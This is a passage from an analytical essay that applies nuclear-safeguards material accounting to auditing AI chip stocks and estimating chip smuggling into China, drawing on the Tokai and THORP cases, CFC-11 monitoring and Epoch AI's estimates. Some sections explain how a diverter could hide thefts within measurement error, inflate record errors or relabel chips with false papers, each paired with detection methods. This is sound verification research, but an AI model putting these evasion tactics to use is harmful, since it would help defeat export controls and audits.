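If inspectors use the same method for the opening and closing counts, and overlook the same warehouses both times, the errors largely cancel because the opening stock is added and the closing stock is subtracted. With perfect correlation between the two errors, the combined error falls from 9,300 to 6,400 and the smallest detectable loss falls to 20,900. If the auditor instead converts servers into chips with the same wrong factor for both the opening stock and imports, the errors reinforce each other because both quantities are added, and the smallest detectable loss rises to 36,500.

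The combined error can be small even when the audit is unreliable. If the importer compiled the year-end "count" from its own import records, the same mistakes appear on both sides and the residual will be close to zero, even if half the chips are in another country.

### When the error is larger than a bomb's worth

Marvin Miller of MIT applied this arithmetic to large nuclear plants in 1990, in a paper that Lyman revisits. His main example was Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to separate plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The expected measurement error for such plants was 1% of the plutonium passing through them. Miller estimated that a plant taking one full inventory a year could reliably detect a loss no smaller than 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

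The 246 kg figure implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg, so stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

The same instruments can detect a much smaller loss at a smaller plant, because the error in kilograms grows with the amount of plutonium processed. Tokai, an older Japanese plant, separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, according to CNIC's *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*. An error of 1% on that amount gives a smallest detectable loss of 8.5 kg. That is close to one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, which doesn't depend on the size of the plant.

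There has been little progress in reducing the error itself. The IAEA's glossary still lists 1% as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing. Lyman reports that the agency once had a relaxed goal based on what it could detect from its accounts, and had apparently dropped it by 1991. He suspects that dropping it hid how poor the accounts were. The agency also uses seals and cameras, but it can't use the balance alone to rule out the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large plant.

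The chip ledger has the same weakness. No treaty defines a significant quantity of chips, but 30,700 is more than the number of A100s probably used to train GPT-4. If the missing chips were H200s running at full speed, in a little over six months they could perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took. A country with ten times as many chips and the same percentage error in its records could lose 307,000 before the auditor could reliably detect the loss.

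### A diverter who knows the error

The statistical test treats theft as an amount added to random noise. A real diverter can choose the amount after studying the noise.

The IAEA calls the simplest way to hide a diversion "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The diverter removes some material, lets the shortage appear in the accounts, and relies on the expected error to explain it. In the invented country, an owner who takes 10,000 chips has a 72% chance of not triggering an alarm that year.

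The owner can sell more chips undetected if it knows which way the records are wrong. Suppose it knows that recorded imports are 9,000 chips too low, which would otherwise produce a surplus of 9,000 in the ledger. It can sell 9,000 chips and the books will balance, or sell 24,000 and the shortage will be 15,000, still below the alarm at 15,300. With these standard errors, honest mistakes produce a surplus of at least 9,000 about one year in six. Auditors should therefore investigate large surpluses as well as shortages, even though a surplus looks harmless.

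Owners can also increase the error themselves. If poor record-keeping doubles the combined error, the smallest detectable loss doubles to about 61,300 chips. An auditor who estimates the error from the owner's past performance would therefore give careless owners a larger allowance for missing chips. The IAEA compares each plant's uncertainty with an international standard. A chip auditor could similarly set a maximum error in advance and treat any larger error as a violation.

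Finally, the owner can use entries that nobody checks. The IAEA's glossary calls these "MUF tuners" and gives discarded material as an example. Unverified scrapping would serve the same purpose for chips.

### Repeated balances and sequential tests

A thief who takes a little every year can stay below the alarm each time. Adding up the residuals helps, because each closing count becomes the next year's opening stock. An error in that count makes one residual too low and the next too high by the same amount. Over $n$ years only the first and last counts matter:

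$$R_1+\dots+R_n = e_{N_0}-e_{N_n}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(e_{M,k}-e_{X,k}+e_{B,k}-e_{L,k}\right)$$

The remaining errors, in imports, exports, production and losses, partly cancel if they are random, but not if they are systematic, for example because the auditor uses the wrong number of chips per server every year. The table gives the smallest steady theft the auditor can detect with 95% probability if the standard errors stay the same.

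| Years added together | Total theft, random errors | Per year, random errors | Per year, systematic flow errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30,700 | 30,700 | 30,700 |
| 4 | 46,400 | 11,600 | 20,900 |
| 10 | 67,600 | 6,800 | 20,200 |

If the errors are random, ten years of records can reveal theft at a much lower annual rate than one year of records can. But by then a thief working at that rate has taken 67,600 chips, more than twice as many as could go undetected in a single year's balance. If the errors are systematic, waiting longer than about four years barely improves detection.

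A running total can also miss theft if earlier chance surpluses offset the losses. In the next example, the country is honest for two years and happens to have surpluses, and then someone starts stealing. No single residual reaches the alarm level of 15,300, and after five years the running total is still below its own alarm level of 25,300.

| Year | Residual | Running total | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
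| 1 | −12,000 | −12,000 | 0 |
| 2 | −6,000 | −18,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 13,000 | −5,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 14,000 | 9,000 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 |

The last column shows a sequential test called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each year the auditor adds the new residual to the running total, subtracts a fixed allowance (here 5,000), and replaces any negative result with zero, so early surpluses don't offset later shortfalls. With an alarm level of 20,000, for example, the auditor detects the theft in year five. The auditor has to choose the allowance and the alarm level together, because a test that runs every year has many chances to raise a false alarm.

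More elaborate sequential tests combine several kinds of data. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) proposes one for a uranium enrichment plant. The algorithm learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when new observations differ too much from it. For chips, the data might include shipments, warranty claims and electricity use. If someone were already stealing during the learning period, the algorithm would treat the theft as part of normal operation.

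Auditors could also draw up balances more often. Miller calculated that weekly inventories at Rokkasho would make a sudden theft of 8 kg detectable, since much less plutonium passes through in a week. But Lyman notes that one inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the plant would do little else. In the chip example, most of the error is in the counts, so quarterly balances, with an error of 5,800 in every count, would lower the smallest detectable loss only from 30,700 to 28,800. They would still reveal a large theft sooner.

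### What happened at Tokai

In January 2003, the Japanese government said that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. The government denied that anyone had removed any plutonium.

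By April it had cut the figure to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Of the rest, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed, and 12 kg was probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes. The accounts had understated these losses. The IAEA endorsed the new figures, but Lyman doubts that anyone could know them so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

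Whether the remaining 59 kg was suspicious depends almost entirely on whether the plant's measurement errors were the same every year or independent. The plant should have extracted about 7.1 tonnes, and we can use the IAEA's 1% as a rough yardstick for the error. If the same 1% error persisted throughout, the standard deviation is 71 kg and a shortfall of 59 kg is unremarkable. If the plant instead made an independent 1% error in each of 25 years, the errors mostly cancel, the standard deviation is only 14 kg, and the shortfall is more than four times that.

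The response was also slow. The IAEA had been sampling the liquid waste under a 1996 agreement, and in 1998 it gave Japan results that differed from the operator's declarations, according to the UN News article *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The public announcement came about five years later. The agency said it remained confident that no material had been diverted.

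At a neighbouring fuel factory, the operator had to dismantle equipment to resolve an imbalance. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, and the operator believed it was powder stuck inside the machinery. Lyman reports that the instrument for measuring this powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so even if the operator was right, the measurement couldn't rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, which brought the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kg.

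### The leak at THORP

The accounts at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, revealed a real loss. In 2004 a pipe began to leak dissolved nuclear fuel into a sealed cell, though none of it left the building. When a camera found the pool in April 2005, it held about 83,000 litres, containing 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium by Lyman's figures, or 22 tonnes and 160 kg according to Livens and Bodel in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*.

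Staff at the plant compared the material that arrived in spent fuel with the material they measured after dissolving the fuel. The two normally agreed to within 0.45%. In August 2004 the difference was 0.59%, which raised no concern. In March 2005 it was 3%, and an independent check confirmed this, but staff attributed it to an error in a complicated calculation and kept the plant running. Differences of 3.9% and 9% followed in April, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and managers ordered an inspection only after those results.

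A statistical test would have raised the alarm at an imbalance of 3%, more than six times the normal margin. Staff at Sellafield had the figure but did not believe it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) recounts that they thought a new, well-built plant could not leak on this scale, so the paperwork had to be wrong. Someone who is certain that a loss is impossible will explain away any residual, so auditors should agree in advance what they will do at each size of imbalance.

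Livens and Bodel say the accounts could take more than a month to produce after a batch of fuel was finished, and that the plant never meant to use them to find leaks. The accounts still worked better than the level gauge in the cell, which was stuck at a normal reading.

### Chips are countable

THORP's staff were wrong to blame the paperwork, but a chip auditor would often be right to. Inspectors have to measure the volume and concentration of plutonium in solution, and every instrument has some error. Chips can be counted, and two careful people counting the same open rack will both get 72.

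Nuclear accountants already distinguish items from bulk material. Fuel assemblies at a reactor are items, and inspectors count them, as *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution Over the Course of a Reactor Cycle* (2010) explains. The IAEA says that where all the material is in the form of items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other value means something is wrong. It uses the statistical test only for bulk material.

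A chip ledger with perfect records would need no statistics. The standard errors in the example reflect duplicate entries, late paperwork, wrong conversion factors and unreported warehouses. The IAEA deliberately excludes mistakes such as mistyped numbers from its estimates of measurement error, but mistakes like these make up most of the error in a chip ledger.

They are also unlikely to follow a normal distribution, since one clerk can enter a shipment of 30,000 chips twice. Without assuming any particular distribution, the most we can say about honest errors with mean zero is Cantelli's inequality:

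$$P(R \geq k\sigma_R) \leq \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

For $k = 3.2$ the limit is about 9%. The earlier figure of one year in 1,500 could therefore be as high as one year in 11, so the auditor should not treat 3.2 standard deviations as near-proof.

An auditor can often find and correct a bookkeeping error. A duplicate invoice is still in the files, and deleting it removes the error completely, whereas nobody can remeasure a tank of plutonium solution that a plant processed last year. The sensible response to a residual of 30,000 chips is to match serial numbers until the gap closes or the auditor has a list of missing chips. This kind of search suits the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, where a more precise standard deviation would add very little.

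*Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) recommends something similar for nuclear material, with a worldwide system of unique identifiers and book inventories that every facility updates daily. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers a version for data centres, in which operators would confidentially report all their hardware to a central authority, but rates it as hard to achieve for now because no such authority exists.

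### CFC-11 and evidence from outside the books

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses part of the same equation. It defines a country's consumption of a chemical as production plus imports minus exports. In the ledger's symbols,

$$B + M - X = (N_1 - N_0) + L$$

so "consumption" covers everything that the country either stored or used up. The treaty calculates this figure from the left-hand side and does not require a count of the right. There is no residual, and a secret factory that supplies secret customers leaves the declared figures unchanged.

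That is roughly what happened with CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. But Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They used a balance for the whole atmosphere:

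$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E - \frac{A}{\tau}$$

Here $A$ is the amount of CFC-11 in the air, $E$ is the emission rate, and $\tau$ is the gas's average lifetime, about 50 years. Scientists can measure $A$ and how fast it changes, so they can solve for $E$ without asking any government. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019).

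Even this evidence needed interpretation, because old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades. The researchers had to show that leaks from existing products were unlikely to explain the rise. The first paper appeared about six years after the increase began.

Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out. IAEA inspectors can learn what a plant has been processing by wiping surfaces with clean cloths and analysing particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

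Chips leave no comparable trace. A chip in a box emits no signal. A working chip emits heat, but that heat is indistinguishable from the heat of other electrical devices and doesn't accumulate in the atmosphere in a form that a distant station could trace to a computer. Satellites may spot the cooling equipment of a large site, but they can't measure a national total.

Missing chips that are running add to the load on the electricity grid, unless their owner has a private generator. At about one kilowatt each, 30,700 missing H100s would use 31 megawatts, or 0.15% of the total in a country that uses 20 gigawatts on average. If 5% of the electricity is lost in transmission, a 3% error in the estimate of those losses would hide all the missing chips.

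## Smuggling: flow across the border that nobody records

A smuggled chip crosses the border like any other, so it belongs in the surface integral even though no customs officer has recorded it. If $S_m$ is the part of the border with accurate records and $S_u$ is the part without them, the net outflow is

$$\oint_S \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA = \int_{S_m} \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA + \int_{S_u} \mathbf{j}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dA$$

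The auditor's figure for exports minus imports covers only the first term on the right. If every other entry in the ledger is correct, the residual equals the second term summed over the reporting period. The residual is positive for a country that loses chips through smuggling and negative for one that gains them.

Smuggled chips can pass through customs without being recorded as chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites press interviews in which Chinese chip sellers described tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Customs officers then record an export of toys, and the count of exported chips stays the same.

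### Which country's books fail to balance

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 10,000 chips to a company in Malaysia, which secretly sends them on to China. Taiwan records the export and no longer has the chips, so its ledger balances. The residuals for Malaysia and China depend on what Malaysia records. The table assumes inspectors can count every chip in all three countries.

| What Malaysia records | Taiwan | Malaysia | China |
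|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The import only | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| The import, and an export to Thailand | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Nothing, because the goods are in transit | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

The false export to Thailand puts the 10,000-chip shortfall in Thailand's ledger. If Malaysia records nothing, no country's ledger shows a shortfall, and the only remaining clue is that Taiwan records exporting more chips to Malaysia than Malaysia records importing from Taiwan.

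China has a surplus in every row, but foreign inspectors have no access to count it.

For some chip models, finding a single chip is enough to show smuggling. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have always needed a US licence for export to China. If the US government has granted none, the predicted stock of Blackwells in China is zero, and even one rack is a surplus that measurement error cannot explain. Older chips are weaker evidence because they may have entered legally. An A100 may have arrived before the controls began in October 2022, and the US government has allowed some H200 sales since December 2025.

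### Diversion cases and the detection rate

Without a count of the chips in China, analysts have to estimate the flow from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimates the flow at two points. Its diversion estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China, and its resale estimate starts with sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass both points, so the two totals should agree, as an exporter's records should agree with an importer's.

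The diversion estimate amounts to

$$T = \frac{rA}{p}$$

where $A$ is the compute in publicly alleged cases, $r$ is the share of it that really reached China, and $p$ is the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light.

For $A$, the database has twelve cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute: the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips that Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed did not find (111,000). The smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

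Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, so Epoch AI discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall. With the midpoints of those ranges, the cases come to

$$rA \approx 0.8 \times (0.75 \times 141{,}000 + 0.5 \times 111{,}000 + 30{,}000) \approx 153{,}000$$

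H100-equivalents, where the 30,000 covers the ten smaller cases. Dividing by different detection rates gives very different totals:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation repeatedly draws every input at random and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces almost the same range, so that rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

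The detection rate is also a guess. The median of about 25% draws on research suggesting that authorities detect roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments.

Delays in bringing charges bias the estimate in the other direction. A defence lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) expects that many current investigations will not lead to charges for several years. The detection rate for 2025 will therefore probably rise, and an analyst who applies the 2024 rate to 2025 now will underestimate that year's smuggling.

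### Counting sellers instead of cases

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters could find these sellers because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China and sellers have to advertise. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Many sellers handled dozens of chips a month, but one described a single order of 2,000.

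Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips that year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, or about 117,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the year's total to about 143,000. The full model produces higher totals because a few very large sellers can raise the average well above the geometric midpoint.

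The range for 2025 is wider, between 20 and 200 sellers, because fewer reports counted them. The model also allows for much larger sellers from April to July, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that one seller moved almost $400 million of chips in those months.

Sales per seller are much more uncertain than the number of sellers. The top of the sales range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers in 2024. Errors that differ from seller to seller would largely cancel, but a misjudgement of the whole market would not. Epoch AI models a mixture of both kinds of error and gets a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

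The medians, taken literally, imply that 170,000 more H100-equivalents arrived in China than left everywhere else. The intervals are too wide for that gap to mean much. The agreement between the two estimates also means little, because the resale interval would have included any diversion estimate from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two estimates also share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale side, although they involve only about 9,000 chips. The overlap could be larger, because the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported during the H20 ban may include some of the same Super Micro servers.

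Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Both distributions have a long tail of high values, so averaging them raises the median. This is why the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, even though that estimate has less weight. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have separate sources of error.

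### Three estimates with shared data

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and re-export some of them.

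As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implies around 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. If two sellers advertise the same distributor's stock, it is also counted twice.

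Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI compares these results with its own (90% intervals in brackets):

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
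| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years combined is 23% higher in number of chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents, so roughly half of the disagreement in H100-equivalents comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024, and more Blackwells in 2025.

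The three results are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate, and half of Epoch AI's method uses the CNAS assumptions about sellers. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent part, because most of the chips it counts are from an indictment and the Megaspeed audit, both of which came after the CNAS report.

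### Smuggled chips beside legal ones

The publicly alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, according to Epoch AI. That implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of China's total compute, including the smuggled chips, at the low end of the interval, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end.

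China spent almost $18 billion on legal H20 imports before the April 2025 ban, but they came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow. The median estimate of smuggled compute is three times that amount.

More recent legal imports are also small compared with smuggling. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 works out to an average of 70,000 smuggled chips per quarter.

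To reliably detect a flow this large, a whole chip ledger would have to be accurate to about 1.4%. If we treat the world outside China as one node, it has lost 466,000 chips. By the earlier rule, a reliably detectable loss is 3.29 times the combined error, so that error could be no more than 142,000 chips, or about 1.4% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Import counts that analysts infer from trade values have errors of around 29%, which is far too high. Nvidia's own sales records might be accurate enough, but someone would still have to count its customers' chips.

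### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg found a GB300 rack that had been pledged for a loan in Shanghai. The finding did not depend on an estimate, because the lender's filing included the rack's serial number. According to Stan, reporters entered that number in a public warranty database, which identified Gigabyte as the manufacturer. A second firm's filings described a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the same data centre.

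Gigabyte then matched the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The company said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It did not name the customer, but believed it had since made further small shipments to it. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Gigabyte says it shipped the racks under an export licence.

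This matches the first example in the table of residuals, with 72 chips instead of 10,000. The seller's records are complete. Malaysia should be 72 chips short unless someone recorded their departure, and China has 72 that should not be there. An inspector in Shanghai could confirm this by checking the chips' built-in keys. If the Malaysian customer could produce a rack with the same serial number and genuine keys, the serial number in the loan filing would be false.

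A smuggler with false paperwork can ship a rack of AI chips as freight without hiding it. The rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but freight companies move heavier goods every day. Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

Loan filings are useful because lenders want to know exactly what they can seize, which gives borrowers a reason to describe their equipment accurately. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes records in a Chinese central-bank registry in which companies linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, listed up to 764 servers and computing modules. Hindustan Times' *3 China companies linked to Alice Huang procured 400 Nvidia AI servers* (2026) covers a separate report,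 based on corporate filings, that may include some of the same machines.

The central-bank records do not establish whether the servers contained banned chips or when they entered China, but one entry helps narrow down the chip model. It lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 quadrillion operations per second, or about 966 trillion each. That is close to the H200's 989.5 trillion at 16 bits and far above the H20's 148 trillion. But the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, is as fast as the H200 at 16 bits. A serial number would distinguish the H800 from the H200.

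Filings can also be wrong. According to filings Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

With enough serial numbers from China, analysts could measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. Suppose investigators found 1,000 smuggled chips there and matched 250 of them to known diversion cases. The detection rate would be about 25%, provided the chips they found were typical of all smuggled chips.

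### The claim of 240,000 chips

In the same month, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* made a much larger allegation, that Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive had facilitated shipments of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, the report says she helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. Grunewald says that the figures come from two people who know her, and that it is unclear how far those figures overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

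The two figures imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, which is plausible for an H100. This only weakly confirms them, since a source or reporter may have calculated one from the other.

The number of chips that crossed the border is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) describes a Korean broadcast in which the same $7.5 billion covers both chips and access to their computing power. Chips that Chinese customers used remotely would still be in South-East Asia, where inspectors could count them. Finding most of the 240,000 chips there would refute the smuggling claim, while invoices whose serial numbers match machines in China would support it.

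An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same computing speed. If all 240,000 H200s were smuggled by the end of 2025 and absent from Epoch AI's database, the alleged total would rise from 282,000 to about 522,000. That could mean the detection rate was much higher than 25% or the true total was much higher than 660,000, but the new case alone is not enough to tell which.

### Fifty-six chips in university contracts

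At the other extreme, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for a total of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers often included restricted chips in large orders with many other products, which makes the chips hard to spot.

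At Epoch AI's central rate for 2025, about 152,000 chips would have entered China in that time, or 2,700 for every chip in the contracts. The gap is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate because the contracts cover public institutions with modest needs, not the companies that build large data centres. The contracts also record sales rather than border crossings, so some of the A100s could have entered China before the controls. Import papers or serial numbers would show when they arrived.

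### What Nvidia says

Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, Grunewald writes, but by December 2026 Huang had told the Senate that he now believes it happens. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that Nvidia's own checks had led to prosecutions. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about the central-bank records.

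The lack of support probably makes smuggled chips less valuable, but they evidently still have some value, since a Shanghai bank accepted a GB300 rack as security for a loan. Nvidia could test many of the claims by comparing the serial numbers in Chinese filings with its sales and warranty records, and could publish the results.

### Who found the smuggling

Most of the evidence came from prosecutors, informants and reporters. Several court cases include alleged smugglers' private messages. In one exchange that Gerut describes, a man responded to his partner's draft sales pitch by telling him not to mention China. Their group had tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks stopped the order. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a fake property company had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

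Megaspeed's figure, which makes up 39% of the alleged compute, is the only large one in Epoch AI's database that comes from balancing flows. The US government had begun investigating the company the year before the audit, so the balance measured a loss that was already suspected.

Juniewicz came closer to finding smuggling from flows alone by comparing Malaysian and Chinese trade records, which showed a $3.2 billion gap in server shipments. If the whole gap were AI servers at $30,000 to $45,000 per accelerator, it would represent 71,000 to 107,000 chips, or 15 to 23% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The true number is probably lower, since part of the gap may have innocent causes.

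## Relabelling: when the records change and the chip does not

A smuggled chip leaves a shortage in one country and a surplus in another, because it can only be in one place. A forged document, however, can give a chip a new model name, serial number, address or owner without changing the number of chips anywhere. Export controls depend on these descriptions, since US law treats a B200 differently from an older chip, and a buyer in Malaysia differently from one in Shanghai. The auditor therefore has to keep separate books for each description, but the number of chips under a given description is not conserved, because relabelling can change it.

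### A balance for each category

Chemists face the same difficulty whenever a reaction turns one substance into another. In the tank with the melting ice, the liquid gained 2 litres a minute and the ice lost the same amount, while the total quantity of water stayed the same. A species balance gives each substance its own equation, with an extra term for conversion. For chips in category $k$, the ledger becomes

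$$N_{k,1} = N_{k,0} + M_k - X_k + B_k - L_k + \sum_j \left(T_{jk} - T_{kj}\right)$$

where $T_{jk}$ is the number of chips whose label changes from $j$ to $k$ during the period. If we add up all the categories, the conversions cancel, as domestic shipments do in a national total, leaving the ordinary chip ledger.

Many conversions are honest, as when an owner sells its chips or a government changes a rule. When the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, every chip the company owned went from having an unlisted owner to having a listed one without leaving its rack. An auditor can enter such conversions in the accounts because a contract or a published order records them, but false paperwork adds a conversion that nobody declares.

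Suppose a country holds 100,000 chips of controlled models and 50,000 of uncontrolled ones. It records exports of 10,000 uncontrolled chips, but 6,000 of those were controlled chips with false papers.

| | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Recorded exports | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Predicted stock | 100,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
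| Counted stock | 94,000 | 46,000 | 140,000 |
| **Residual** | **6,000** | **−6,000** | **0** |

The total still balances, but the controlled category has a shortage and the other category has an equal surplus. This pattern points to relabelling, because ordinary theft would cause the shortage without the surplus.

This pattern also makes relabelling easier to detect. If each category's residual has an independent error of 2,000 chips, the smallest loss an auditor can reliably detect from the controlled ledger alone is about 6,600 chips. Subtracting one residual from the other doubles the signal but raises the error only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the limit falls to about 4,700, which is low enough to detect the 6,000 chips. An inspector who confuses two models during the count would produce the same pattern, so the auditor should recheck the count before suspecting anyone.

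The exporter can remove the pattern by relabelling the stock as well. If it marks 6,000 of the remaining uncontrolled chips as controlled, inspectors who read the labels will count 100,000 and 40,000, and every residual will be zero.

### What the item is

The crudest false label misstates what is in the box. Chinese sellers, for example, described shipping servers labelled as tea or toys. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports a similar case, in which Taiwanese prosecutors allege that the suspects falsified both the name of the goods and the destination on an export declaration. The declaration listed a country in Northeast Asia, but more than ten Super Micro servers, worth about $312,500 each, went to Hong Kong through a third location. Prosecutors were still investigating whether the servers had continued to mainland China.

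Falsely describing servers at the border does not necessarily change the count of goods leaving a port, because the same number of boxes leaves either way. But the place where the servers were supposed to be will have a shortage unless something else replaces them.

Older chips make a convenient replacement. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 B200s, and its owner secretly sells 4,000 of them and puts 4,000 A100s in their place. Taking a B200 as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents and an A100 as 0.3, the books look like this:

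| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declared: 10,000 B200s | 10,000 | 23,000 |
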